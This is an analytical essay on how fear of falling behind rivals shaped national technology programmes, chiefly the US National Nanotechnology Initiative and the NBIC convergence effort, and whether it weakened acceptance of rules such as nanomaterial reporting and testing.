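# Fear of Falling Behind in National Technology Programmes: Convergence Programmes, Races and the Acceptance of Rules

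## Convergence programmes and two claims about the fear of falling behind

Technological convergence happens when separate fields of science and engineering come to depend on one another, so that progress in one speeds up progress in the others. Since about 2000 several governments, most visibly that of the United States, have funded research to encourage it. Officials have often also justified the funding by warning that a rival would get there first if the country did not act. Two claims about this fear recur in the debate. The first is that it unites officials, firms, scientists and advocates behind a programme, and the second is that it makes them less willing to accept rules.

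### Convergence and the NBIC fields

The best-known grouping consists of nanotechnology (the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, a nanometre being a billionth of a metre), biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. An American report of 2002 grouped them under the abbreviation NBIC, but talk of convergence is older. *Challenges and Opportunities for Innovation through Technology* (2014), by staff of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, traces it back to the rise of materials science in the 1950s and finds it again in computing, in biotechnology and in the merging of telephone and broadcasting networks in the 1990s.

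The OECD staff also distinguish "converging technologies" from "technology convergence". The first is a policy label, useful for grouping promising fields and setting priorities, while the second refers to actual cases of convergence in laboratories and firms. The policy label is easy to broaden. Helbing and Ienca (2024), in *Why converging technologies need converging international regulation*, complain that the concept has long lacked a clear definition, and their own definition covers any spread of sensors and computing through everyday objects and living bodies.

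A machine that reads DNA through a nanopore is a convenient real example. *Protein Design Meets Single-Molecule Detection* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes the principle. A thin membrane divides a salt solution into two chambers, each with an electrode. The membrane blocks ions, so no current flows until someone inserts a protein with a tiny hole through it. Ions then pass through the hole and produce a steady current. DNA is negatively charged, so the voltage pulls a single strand through the same hole. Each of the four bases (the letters of the genetic code) obstructs the ions to a different degree, so the sequence can be worked out from the changes in the current.

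Working out the sequence from the current is a computing problem. Several bases sit in the hole at once and the strand moves at an uneven speed, so no current level corresponds to a single base. According to *Comprehensive benchmark and architectural analysis of deep learning models for nanopore sequencing*, programmers began with statistical tests, then moved to hidden Markov models (a way of inferring unseen states from a noisy signal) and now use neural networks. Oxford Nanopore Technologies released the first commercial devices in 2014.

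The early pores came from bacteria, but few natural pores suit the task, so researchers have begun to design new ones by computer. In *Generative design of programmable asymmetric β-barrel nanopores*, Philomin, Sonigra and colleagues (2026) trained software to do this. Researchers had determined only 699 structures of the relevant kind by experiment, too few to learn from, so the team took 485,000 structures predicted by AI and filtered them down to 117,447 good ones. They characterised 48 of the resulting designs, with pores 0.7 to 1.5 nanometres wide, and showed that the method yields pores that sense ions and let DNA through. Even with the better of the team's two design models, only 13.5% to 22.2% of designs became working pores, depending on the size of the barrel.

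Protein databases grow largely because DNA sequencing is cheap, so a better pore would eventually give more data to the software that designs the next one. But Liu and Xu wrote in late 2025 that the use of designed pores in high-throughput sequencing was "still on the horizon". Cognitive science plays no part in this example.

### From research trend to national programme

Laboratories can converge like this even if no government has made it a goal. A trend becomes a programme when a government gives it a budget, a coordinating office and a stated national goal. A convergence programme is one that develops several technologies together because its backers expect each to speed up the others.

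The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), the president requested $1.45 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, and total funding since 2001 comes to nearly $47 billion. A National Nanotechnology Coordination Office supports the work of 20 departments, agencies and commissions. The first of the NNI's five goals is to ensure that the United States "remains a world leader" in the field. The Council justifies the spending largely by its benefits to other fields, including AI, quantum information science and biotechnology, so the NNI works as a convergence programme although its name mentions only one technology. The budget total is the sum of what each agency counts as nanotechnology, and may include research that the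 agencies would have funded anyway.

Israel set up a smaller programme in 2007, with a national committee for converging technologies and $120–130 million in funding up to 2012. NBIC in the United States is a more doubtful case. OECD staff cite the view of CONTECS, a European research project, that NBIC was never a major policy initiative and served mainly to argue for nanotechnology funding, with "visions" instead of genuine roadmaps.

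### Being behind, believing it and saying it

The CONTECS view is about motive, which is also hard to establish when officials warn about rivals. An official who warns that the country is falling behind may be right, may believe it and be wrong, or may not believe it and simply want a larger budget. Whether a country trails is a matter of measurement, and the measures (patents, sales, systems in service) can give conflicting results. What officials believe is mostly private. Only their statements are reliably on record, so people often use them in place of evidence about what officials believe or whether the country trails.

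Fear of falling behind is the belief that a rival is ahead or soon will be, and that trailing would be harmful. Both beliefs are necessary, because a government may know that it trails in some field and not mind. A country in the lead can also have this fear, since a goal of "remaining" first makes sense only to people who think they are first and could lose that position.

Talk of a race can have effects even when it is insincere. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat the risks of race rhetoric separately from the risks of an actual race, and worry that the rhetoric alone could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance. They also point out that the talk reflects real developments, such as research groups competing for scarce talent and China announcing ambitious goals for leadership in AI. Readers in one capital may take a budget pitch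 made in another as sincere evidence of a threat.

What a country stands to lose by falling behind also matters. A country that comes second economically can often buy, license or copy what the leader has made, and both may end up richer. In a military contest, a rival's gain may directly reduce a country's own safety. This can create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind.

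Advocates of convergence have rarely kept the two apart. In *Progress in convergence*, Bainbridge and Roco (2006) base the case for the NBIC fields on economic growth, human welfare and national security together. Many of the technologies are also dual-use, meaning that they serve both civilian and military purposes, which makes the two harder to separate. Chatham House (2026), the London institute of international affairs, describes commercial AI firms as increasingly embedded in defence, a trend its analysts call "patriotic tech". As the total NNI budget shrinks, the Department of War's share is rising, from about 17% of spending in 2024 to about 27% of the 2026 request.

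People also use the word "race" both for contests with a finish line and for open-ended ones. A technology race is a contest in which each side's best pace depends on the other's, because the sides think that being first, or not being last, matters. When two firms chase the same patent, there is a finish line, and the slower firm can lose everything through a six-month delay. In an open-ended competition, such as the one to make better aircraft, a firm that is six months late loses something like six months of sales and may catch up.

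Writers disagree about which kind describes AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, contains a debate over whether the greatest danger lies in the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence or in the race towards it. That question assumes some point of arrival. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from oiip, an Austrian institute of international affairs, is subtitled *The Race That Isn't One* and examines how states and firms use policy to keep an advantage and deny it to competitors. If fear does make people resist rules, it should do so most strongly where they believe in a finish line, whether or not one exists.

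### Governance constraints, from mildest to strictest

A governance constraint is any rule, test, reporting duty, moratorium or treaty that limits how a technology is developed or used. Nanomaterials provide an example of almost every grade of constraint.

Funded risk research is the mildest measure on the scale. It stops nobody by itself, but it is included because later rules depend on its findings. The NNI has a budget line for "responsible development", which stood at $53.9 million in 2024, or 2.4% of the total. The request for 2026 is $15.5 million, about 1.1%, and includes nothing for the federal institute that studies workplace safety.

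The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act* sets out a rule, in force since August 2017, that required companies to report once on the nanoscale substances they already made or processed. They had to give each substance's identity, volume, uses and exposure, and any safety data they already had, but did not have to run new tests.

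Pre-market testing goes further, because regulators can hold a product back. A company that wants to make a new chemical in the United States must first notify the EPA, which can then require tests, restrict uses or limit releases into the environment. The EPA has reviewed more than 160 such notices for nanoscale materials since 2005. This system is milder than the licensing of medicines, where the maker must show safety before any sale, because the EPA decides case by case whether to order tests.

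*Size Matters!* (2003), by ETC Group, which campaigns on the social effects of new technologies, called on governments to impose a moratorium, a halt until some condition is met, on synthetic nanoparticles. It argued that companies were scaling up production without testing for health and environmental harm.

Treaties are among the strictest rules, since a state cannot rewrite one alone. Helbing and Ienca propose checking converging technologies against the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions. Most technologies will never have a treaty of their own. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Soft law* (2017) describes treaties as too resource-intensive for the purpose and turns to "soft law", meaning standards, guidelines and codes of conduct that are not legally binding. Soft law is among the least strict kinds of rule unless customers or insurers insist on it.

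A national moratorium binds only the country that adopts it, while a treaty also binds its rival, so someone afraid of falling behind could reject the moratorium and welcome the treaty, even though the treaty is stricter. Being ahead can also be a reason to accept limits. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who works on military technology, made this argument about implants and related research. Times Higher Education's *Nanotechnology* quotes him as saying that the United States was so far ahead that it would lose nothing by slowing down, and could gain time for an international agreement.

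### The coalition claim and the constraint claim

The coalition claim is that fear of falling behind unites governmental and nongovernmental actors behind a programme. The constraint claim is that fear of falling behind lowers the willingness to accept governance constraints. Either claim can be true without the other. Officials could point to a rival to win broad support for a programme and still write safety research and reporting duties into it. A ministry could also drop a rule for fear of a rival, despite protests from scientists and advocates.

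The coalition claim would be weaker if programmes that nobody justified by a rival attracted equally broad support, if firms and scientists had signed up before the alarm, or if groups sharing the same fear split over what to do. Money is the obvious competing explanation, because laboratories and companies gain from a large budget whatever they think of foreign rivals. Early testimony does not settle the question. In 2003 ETC Group described senior US officials and industry devising a new "Manhattan" or "Apollo" project around the NBIC fields. That is a coalition of a sort, but the motive in the account is American dominance, which is closer to ambition than to fear. ETC Group, which made this charge as an advocate, also stayed outside the coalition.

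It would count against the constraint claim if willingness to accept rules held steady or rose as a rival drew closer, or if countries that thought they were behind adopted equally strict rules as early as the leaders did. If the people who feel most threatened preferred joint limits to no limits, that would at least narrow the claim to rules that bind only one side.

Missing or weakened rules are poor evidence for the constraint claim by themselves. The 2026 NNI request cuts responsible development by 71% from its 2024 level, against 36% for the whole initiative, in a document that commits the administration to "unrivalled American leadership". This appears to support the constraint claim. But the request also cuts education and workforce money by 66%, and fear of a rival is unlikely to make officials want fewer trained engineers. General austerity explains both cuts about as well. Similarly,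 Helbing and Ienca cite the failure of the United Nations to agree on a framework for autonomous weapons, but a failed negotiation does not show which of its many possible causes mattered.

### Kinds of evidence and their usual weaknesses

Both claims connect a state of mind with conduct, and most evidence records only one of the two.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Usual weakness |
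|---|---|---|
| Programme documents and speeches | Which reasons people gave, to whom and when | What people said may not be what moved them |
| Comparison between countries | Whether states in different competitive positions made different rules | There are few cases, and they also differ in law, industry and public opinion |
| Historical cases | Whether the alarm came before the money, and whether the rival really was ahead | Historians know what officials at the time did not, and the dramatic episodes get most of the attention |
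| Formal models | What follows from stated aims, payoffs and information | The result can change with the assumptions, and real governments may not fit them |
| Experiments | Whether a rival's progress changes choices when all else stays equal | Volunteers playing for small stakes are not ministers |
| Surveys | What people say they would support | Answers shift with the wording and cost nothing to give |
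| Measurements of leads and of the cost of rules | Whether a gap existed, and how much a rule slowed anyone down | They leave out what nobody can count, and do not reveal what officials believed |
| Records of recent decisions | Which limits governments and firms accepted or refused | Many causes act at once, and the internal papers are usually still closed |

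## Programme documents: the American case for nanotechnology and converging technologies

The NNI began inside the federal government, at a time when few companies were working on nanotechnology. *Konvergierende Technologien und Wissenschaften* (Coenen 2008), a background paper for the German parliament's technology assessment office, traces it to informal preparations from 1996. In September 1998 the National Science and Technology Council, a cabinet-level White House body, set up a working group of several agencies, chaired by Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's basic research. The group's one outside adviser, the futurist and business consultant James Canton, advised on public affairs. The group proposed a national initiative in March 1999.

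President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) at Caltech in January 2000. He asked his audience to imagine materials with ten times the strength of steel, the contents of the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube, and tests that could find a tumour only a few cells in size. He said some of this would take 20 years or more. In this passage he spoke only of benefits and named no rival. An industry lobbyist quoted it with approval at the Senate's first hearing on nanotechnology, in September 2002.

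### The budget

The figures below come mostly from the Congressional Research Service. They are not adjusted for inflation, so the early growth looks larger than it was and the later decline looks smaller.

| Fiscal year | NNI funding | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $464 million | Appropriated by Congress |
| 2002 | $579 million | Appropriated |
| 2003 | $679 million | Requested by the president |
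| 2008 | $1.49 billion | Appropriated |
| 2010 | $1.9 billion | Appropriated (the peak) |
| 2015 | $1.5 billion | Estimate |
| 2026 | $1.45 billion | Requested |

Both parties supported the growth. Clinton, a Democrat, started the programme, and George W. Bush, a Republican, asked for more money every year, and Congress provided it. Agencies that joined did not have to pay into a central fund.

The decline in American funding after 2010 counts against the view that worry about rivals set the budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), competition for leadership was intensifying as other countries raised their spending. By then American funding had fallen by about a fifth from its peak, and bills to renew the programme's legal basis had failed in three Congresses. Congress was holding down federal spending generally in those years,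 which probably explains much of the fall. People in Washington were still voicing worry about rivals, but that was not enough to protect the programme.

### Who spoke of rivals in 2002

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, chaired the Senate hearing. On the same day he and George Allen, a Virginia Republican, introduced a bill to set up a national nanotechnology research programme by law. Wyden told his colleagues that without organised federal support "the country runs the risk of falling behind other nations." He then warned, in four similarly worded statements, that America risked missing the next generation of nanotechnology, revolutions in electronics and health care, and a host of other breakthroughs. Most of these would be losses from delay whether or not another country got there first.

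Both sponsors seem to have thought that the United States was ahead and to have feared losing that lead. Wyden's written statement is about helping the country "remain the world's leader". Allen said that the country had been at the forefront of nearly every important technology since the Industrial Revolution and had to continue to lead, and he called the bill vital for "our competitive edge".

The White House witness, Richard Russell of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a different argument. He said that basic research in the field was complex, costly and risky, so companies could not count on a return in the short to medium term and would not pay for it themselves. He was asking for an increase of 17% and wanted American industry to prosper from the investment, but he named no foreign competitor. His argument is the standard economic case for public research, and it would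 apply equally to a country with no competitors.

F. Mark Modzelewski, executive director of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, relied much more on foreign competition in his argument. He told the senators that the United States was not dominating nanotechnology as it had dominated earlier technologies, and that foreign competitors were outpacing it "in several areas". His written statement lists 14 countries as significant players, from Japan and China to Ireland, but does not identify the areas or the countries that led in them. He also said that more than half of the world's nanotechnology start-ups were American, and that their number had grown from about 100 to about 1,000 in three years.

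The Alliance had its own financial reasons to talk about competition. Its members had trouble paying for the stage between a laboratory result and a product, which investors call the valley of death, and few government programmes covered it. Foreign governments' spending was a good argument for funding this stage. But the Alliance did not act as if it feared foreign competition. It had affiliates in the European Union and Canada, and said that 11 countries had asked for its help in building up local industries.

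Modzelewski also wrote that the announcement of the NNI had started "a global contest for dominance", and that awareness of the American effort had fuelled the growth in funding abroad. He then gave that growth as a reason to expand the American effort. This resembles a security dilemma, although the stakes were commercial and Modzelewski thought the contest would be good for consumers. More than 60 countries had started national programmes by 2008, many of them on the American model. It is hard to tell how many acted out of fear, since a science ministry may also copy a successful programme because it looks like a good idea or because its own researchers ask for one.

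His testimony also bears on the coalition claim, because it gives an order of events. Five years before the hearing, he said, only a few companies, such as IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments, were doing research at this scale. A survey from about 2000 had found that fewer than 5% of chief executives knew what nanotechnology was. By 2002 nearly every manufacturer in the Fortune 500 had a project under way, and Modzelewski praised the NNI as a case where government had more vision than the private sector. If he was right, most firms joined after the money arrived, and the warnings about rivals were part of a campaign to enlarge an existing programme. Money explains that sequence better than fear does. However, he was flattering the officials whose programme he wanted to expand, and the planners of the late 1990s may well have had Japan or Europe in mind before any firm did.

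Modzelewski's testimony is a difficult case for the constraint claim. He reported that chief executives were uneasy about the lack of health and safety research, and that more than one had asked whether the industry was sitting on "the next asbestos". Wyden wanted the programme to consider ethical and social concerns alongside the science. So the two speakers who warned most clearly about other nations also asked for more attention to risk. But safety research is the mildest constraint, and a company worried about lawsuits can want it and still oppose compulsory testing.

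### The 2003 Act and the advisers' review

Congress passed a version of the bill in 2003 as the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which made rivalry, one of several arguments in 2002, an aim in law. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology and U.S. Competitiveness* (2008) reproduces the act's goals, which include "ensuring United States global leadership in the development and application of nanotechnology", raising productivity and industrial competitiveness, and getting research into private companies faster.

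The Act set a goal of leadership, but Congress appropriated only $2.9 billion of the $3.7 billion authorised for five agencies over four years. The Act also left out the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded nanotechnology anyway, so it did not cover the military research where a rival's lead would matter most for security.

The Act also ordered the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the programme within three years. The Council was to consider whether machines could one day assemble products molecule by molecule and whether self-replicating robots might be dangerous. It was also to study human enhancement (the use of technology to raise healthy people's abilities) and artificial intelligence superior to humans. According to Coenen, the expert committee examined molecular manufacturing but left out enhancement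 and superhuman AI because it found them too speculative. The lawmakers who wrote leadership into the statute had thus wanted a broader inquiry into the more alarming possibilities than the scientists carried out.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology carried out another review. The National Research Council had recommended an independent advisory board in 2002, but Russell told the Senate that the president's existing advisers could do the job. In *The National Nanotechnology Initiative at Five Years* (2005), the advisers found that the United States led the world in nanotechnology by most measures, including start-ups, patents and scientific papers. Federal spending was about a quarter of government spending worldwide. The advisers added that the lead was under growing pressure from other countries.

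A finding like this supports more funding almost regardless of the facts, because a large lead can be taken as evidence that the programme works and a shrinking one as evidence that it needs more money. The advisers may have been right on both points, but they were presidential appointees reviewing one of the president's priorities. Their review also could not show that the United States would have done worse with a smaller budget.

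### Was the United States behind?

In 2008 the Congressional Research Service tried to assess how competitive the United States was in nanotechnology and concluded that nobody could say with authority. Analysts usually judge competitiveness by revenue, market share and trade, but nobody had such data for nanotechnology. This was partly because companies use its techniques in many industries, in products such as sunscreen, computer memory and car parts, and products that rely on it generally make up only a small fraction of those industries' sales. Wyden had asked in 2002 for studies comparing the American effort with those of other countries. Six years later the government still did not collect figures on nanotechnology revenue, trade or jobs.

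The analysts therefore used the available data on research spending, scientific papers and patents. By these measures the United States appeared to be the overall leader, although other countries might lead in particular areas. More than half of some 600 products that companies described as using nanotechnology came from firms based in the United States. In a survey of American business leaders in the field, 63% thought the country led the world in research and commercialisation, while 7% thought it lagged.

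These answers mean that few of the people who ran the businesses believed the country was already behind, but they do not show that the talk of falling behind was insincere. Charles Vest, president of the National Academy of Engineering, said in 2008 that nanotechnology was the first emerging technology in which the United States did not have "a huge lead". A modest lead could feel like a decline to someone used to the early years of semiconductors, satellites and biotechnology.

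The analysts described several weaknesses in the indicators. Basic research can take decades to lead to a product, if it ever does. An American company may manufacture abroad, and a foreign student trained in an American laboratory may go home to start a firm. American universities also publish their basic research, so competitors can read it. If the leader publishes most of its findings, a country a year or two behind in basic science loses less than the language of a race suggests.

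The result also depended on how people compared spending. In figures from Lux Research, a consulting firm, the United States led in total spending but fell behind after adjustments for purchasing power and population. The purchasing power adjustment reflects that a dollar buys more of a researcher's time where wages are lower. In 2008 the NNI budget came to about $5 for each American. A country of 50 million people with a budget of $300 million would spend a fifth as much as the United States in total but more per person, at $6.

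Total spending and spending per head are both legitimate measures, so an advocate could choose the unfavourable comparison without saying anything false. Total spending is the better guide to where most discoveries will come from, since a discovery is just as useful to a country of 300 million as to one of 50 million. Spending per head shows how high a priority a government gives the field. Adjusting for purchasing power is reasonable for salaries but misleading for instruments, which laboratories everywhere buy at similar prices.

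Estimates of what a country would lose by falling behind were no firmer. Modzelewski's Alliance predicted a world market of more than $225 billion by 2005. Lux Research put actual revenue from products incorporating nanotechnology at $50 billion in 2006. Some of the difference probably comes from definitions, because an estimate can include all, part or none of the value of a car with a nanotube in its fuel line. The senators in 2002 heard the larger figures, including the forecast of a trillion-dollar industry that Wyden repeated, and had little means of checking them.

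### The NBIC workshop

Some of the NNI's planners tried to extend the initiative when it was less than two years old and its budget was growing. In December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, the NSF and the Department of Commerce held a workshop on combining the four NBIC fields to improve human performance. Roco and his NSF colleague William Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion, edited the workshop's report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002).

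The group that started the effort included Canton, Stanley Williams of Hewlett-Packard and Gerold Yonas of Sandia National Laboratories, a government-owned, privately run centre for military and security research. In the opening part of the report, Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, and people from Commerce, NASA, Sandia, Hewlett-Packard and Canton's Institute for Global Futures set out the case. The head of the defence sciences office at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for speculative research, took part in the workshops. On paper, the coalition was as broad as the NNI's had been at its start.

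The argument from rivalry is prominent in the report. Coenen reproduces a table of its main ideas, whose first entry is an "NBIC strategy for technological and economical competitiveness". The report includes a warning that the country could fall behind, and Phillip Bond, the Commerce Department's under secretary for technology, made the case in terms of American leadership. But far more of the report is devoted to promises, including direct communication between brains, a map of the human mind modelled on the genome project, and a science that could predict how societies behave. The editors expected a new renaissance and a golden age.

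Bond was frank about the purpose of such promises, arguing that hype gets budgets passed. Coenen describes his approach as a strategy of "hype and hope" aimed at political Washington. Bond's own examples of what convergence would bring were "the deaf to hear, the blind to see, every child to be fed". Gingrich advised the planners to set unreasonable goals.

This candour makes the warnings in the same report harder to interpret. Contributors who openly recommend exaggerating hopes to win money could also exaggerate dangers for the same reason. Bond may have believed what he said about American leadership, since a politician can think a cause is sound and still think it needs advertising. But the warnings would be stronger evidence of belief if the report did not also contain the advice on hype.

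The terrorist attacks added another kind of fear. Yonas proposed a new science, "socio-tech", that would use the NBIC fields to predict and influence the behaviour of individuals, groups and whole societies, for example to counter terrorism. He and a colleague later argued that convergence itself might push the world to the edge of chaos, so the United States and its allies had to act early, using the same technologies.

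Coenen finds several indications that the military themes entered the initiative mainly after 11 September. Canton had already written about the convergence of nanotechnology with computers, networks and biotechnology in 1999, and Roco had publicly outlined the NBIC concept before the workshop. The promoters seem to have started with a programme and then attached the most urgent fear of the time to it.

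The report also asked for mild constraints. It recommended that the government fund research on the ethical and social consequences of convergence and that a government body monitor undesirable side effects. A monitor with authority to demand corrections would have gone further than most of what the NNI was doing at the time.

Coenen judges that the promoters' publications lagged well behind existing scholarship on ethics, and either passed over relevant work or caricatured it. Technologies for disabled people were central to the report's promises, yet the promoters did little to find out what disabled people thought of them. Gregor Wolbring, a researcher and disability activist who questioned the purely medical view of disability, attended the first workshop but took no part in the later ones. The NSF paid for the workshops and several of the publications as part of the NNI, and classed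 them as an important element of its research into ethical, legal and social implications. Some of the money counted as scrutiny of nanotechnology therefore went to promoting its successor, converging technologies.

### How NBIC faded

In *Scientists of Very Small Draw Disciplines Together*, a newspaper report from a three-day meeting in Los Angeles in February 2003, Feder wrote that promoters of convergence were preparing to ask the Bush administration for hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Supporters described convergence as vital to the nation's security and economic power. They had not yet agreed whether to pronounce the abbreviation "EN-bick" or "NIB-bick". Roco, who by then was running an initiative worth $780 million a year, told the meeting that "we have an obligation not to get sidetracked."

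The campaign did not get the money it sought. Coenen went through the budget documents and found one sentence on convergence, which appeared in the president's budgets for both 2003 and 2004. It promised new discoveries and innovation in many areas of the economy, listed the social sciences in place of cognitive science, and did not mention human enhancement. Later budgets did not mention convergence, and neither did the 2003 Act, although Congress was writing the Act just as the campaign reached its height.

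According to Coenen, NBIC never became an official initiative on the level of the NNI. It peaked in 2003 and 2004 and then declined. DARPA and other military research bodies withdrew, except for Yonas's group at Sandia. Several of the most active supporters at the NSF and Commerce left their posts or lost influence, and the part of the Commerce Department that had backed NBIC closed in August 2007. Its promoters held four conferences between 2001 and 2005 and no large one in the following years. Experts he and other researchers interviewed agreed that it had had little effect on research policy. One lasting effect was on social science, where NSF-funded scholars continued to study the implications of convergence, sometimes critically.

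Members of the President's Council on Bioethics, religious conservatives and parts of the environmental movement attacked NBIC. *Carried Away with Convergence*, published in The New Atlantis, compared the report's tone to a 1950s magazine article about the wonders of the year 2000 and called its contents a collection of "various and unrelated statements". Coenen doubts that the critics ended the initiative. As far as he can tell, politicians took hardly any notice of the criticism or of NBIC itself.

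Observers abroad noticed NBIC much more. Many took it for an official American programme, although its publications carried disclaimers and Bainbridge called it an influential network. The confusion was understandable, since NSF staff who were not involved had announced its activities as official. By 2004, European experts had written their own agenda. If people in other countries felt they had to keep up, some were comparing themselves with a programme that the American government had never adopted.

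### What the NNI had that NBIC lacked

The promoters of both programmes appealed to worry about rivals, so that worry does not explain why one lasted and the other did not. If anything, NBIC had the advantage, because the attacks of 2001 were still recent and the Pentagon's research agency was taking part. Fear, or at least talk of it, was therefore not enough to hold a coalition together.

The most obvious difference between the NNI and NBIC was funding. An agency that joined the NNI kept control of its own budget, counted work towards the initiative that it was often already doing, and could expect a share of the increases. NBIC's promoters asked for a new programme, and no agency could be sure it would benefit. The NNI also had a permanent place in government, with a cabinet-level council above it, an office to coordinate it, and from 2003 a statute. NBIC depended on a few committed individuals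 and lost its support when they left.

The NNI also had supporters outside government who stood to lose if it ended. By 2002 the field had about a thousand start-ups, and officials in 35 American states had asked the NanoBusiness Alliance for help in developing local industry. Wyden and Allen could each point to research in their home states, Oregon and Virginia. Executives from Hewlett-Packard and IBM spoke at NBIC meetings, but it is hard to name a company whose sales depended on the four fields advancing together. Cognitive science was the weakest of the four. Its definition kept changing, and one of Bainbridge's versions included philosophy, economics and sociology.

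Another difference was in the promoters' attitude to futurists. Contributors to a volume on nanotechnology's social implications, from a workshop in September 2000, had criticised the most extreme futurists, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Eric Drexler, who had popularised the idea of molecular machines. A year later the NBIC group put human enhancement at the centre of its programme. Bainbridge went on to seek an alliance with the transhumanists, a movement that wants to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, including death. Coenen does not think this was foolish at the time. Enthusiasm among futurists had already helped the NNI, and a public debate in 2000 about whether such technologies could destroy humanity had not visibly harmed its funding. The promoters had some reason to expect that bold visions would help again.

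The two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. They are also not independent, since Roco was the central figure in both and NBIC began as a possible successor to a programme that had only just been funded. A Congress that has recently doubled one programme's budget may not want to start another, however good the argument.

Coenen also raises the possibility that the NSF's most important rival was another American agency, the NIH, which funds medical research and is much larger. From statements by the NSF's former director and from earlier research, he infers that the NSF's original motive for moving into biology and brain science was probably to protect the standing it had gained relative to the NIH through the NNI. This would explain why NBIC included cognitive science. Foreign competition does not explain it, because no one in these documents identifies a foreign country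 as being ahead in that field.

DARPA had been interested in enhancing soldiers' abilities long before the workshop, and after it withdrew from NBIC it continued to fund research on brain-machine links under other names.

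## Comparison between countries: replies to the American programmes and rules for nanomaterials

Officials in other countries studied both American initiatives, and many drew up programmes of their own. Their replies can be compared because governments saw the same American example at about the same time but had different laws, industries and voters. If fear of falling behind decided what governments do, governments with the same fear should have made similar programmes, and the more worried ones should have written looser rules. The comparison is rough because there are few cases and officials read one another's plans.

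### The spread of nanotechnology programmes

In 1997 Western Europe, Japan and the United States each spent about $120 million of public money on nanotechnology. Roco (2001), in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, collected the budgets that governments reported, in millions of dollars:

| | 1997 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 126 | 200 | 225 |
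| Japan | 120 | 245 | 550 |
| United States | 116 | 270 | 422 |
| Other countries | 70 | 110 | 380 |
| Total | 432 | 825 | 1,577 |

Japan more than doubled its nanotechnology budget in the year after Clinton announced the NNI, and its 2001 figure was higher than that of the United States. But the Japanese figure includes a supplement of $140 million, and Roco was not sure that all of it fitted the American definition of nanotechnology. Without the supplement, the United States was still narrowly ahead.

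Spending abroad had also been growing before the NNI received any money. Governments outside the United States raised their budgets by about three-quarters between 1997 and 2000, so the American programme at most sped up a trend.

Roco heard large companies and several countries talk of "not losing the train this time". They thought they had missed out on the genome project, biotechnology and information technology. This is a clear case of fear of falling behind, based on past defeats. However, Roco did not name the speakers, and as the NNI's chief architect he had an interest in showing that others took the field seriously.

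Japan announced a national programme in April 2001 and South Korea in July. The European Community, Germany, China and Taiwan followed in 2002. In a 2023 retrospective for the National Science Foundation, Roco counted about 80 countries with nanotechnology activities by 2005, "partially inspired or motivated by the NNI". Somewhat more than 60 countries had a national programme, which is a stricter test than having an "activity".

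Worry about falling behind spread between countries largely through statistics. Before the NNI, American planners sent experts around the world to survey foreign research, and the survey helped win recognition for the idea of a national effort. Ministries in other countries could then cite the NNI to their own treasuries. Roco collected the new foreign budgets and briefed the US Senate on them in May 2001, and at the 2002 hearing Modzelewski used the growth abroad as a reason to spend more at home. Nobody had to exaggerate, because each new programme did make the others look smaller.

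Europeans could point to a different gap, in private funding. In 2004 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reported that private sources paid for 56% of research and development in the EU, against 66% in the United States and 73% in Japan. Public money was less of a problem. By 2010, according to Roco (2012), the EU's 27 members together spent about $2.2 billion on nanotechnology, and the United States spent under $2 billion.

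When many countries enter a field, the early leaders' shares of its papers are almost certain to fall. American researchers published about 10,000 nanotechnology papers in 2000 and about 40,000 in 2017, according to a review of the NNI by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Over the same period, the American share of the world total fell from about a third to about a fifth. An official could accurately describe this as a fourfold increase in output or as a loss of leadership.

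### The European report of 2004

Mike Rogers, a programme officer in the Commission's foresight unit, was among the first in Brussels to read the NBIC report of 2002. He argued in memos that the Commission should take up the report's technical ideas but set them within European values, with a larger role for the social sciences. According to Nordmann's *European Experiments* (2009), Rogers's draft brief for an expert group began with the potential impact of convergence on "EU competitiveness and societal fabric" and the EU's possible response. The final mandate was worded to avoid presenting the group as an answer to the United States.

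Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt, was the group's rapporteur and says he is not a neutral witness. The draft brief is still good evidence of motive, because Rogers wrote it for colleagues, not the public.

The group had 25 members under Kristine Bruland, a historian of technology at the University of Oslo, and it reported in July 2004. *Converging Technologies* (Nordmann 2004) presents convergence as a means to advance the Lisbon Agenda, the 2000 strategy for making the EU the world's most competitive knowledge economy. The group argued that governments would have to make decisions on this fast-moving research "if only because of related efforts in the United States, Japan, and elsewhere". This argument resembles the American one.

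The group proposed a very different programme. The Americans had started with four fields and asked what they could do together. The group defined converging technologies as technologies and bodies of knowledge that "enable each other in the pursuit of a common goal", so somebody had to choose the goal first. Its examples were software for a continent with many languages, the treatment of obesity, and buildings that generate energy and recycle waste. Any discipline could join if the goal required it. The group called this approach Converging Technologies for the European Knowledge Society, or CTEKS.

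It also declined to make human enhancement the aim. It recommended engineering "for" the mind and body, such as better tools for making decisions or monitoring one's health, over engineering "of" the mind and body, such as implants that raise mental capacity.

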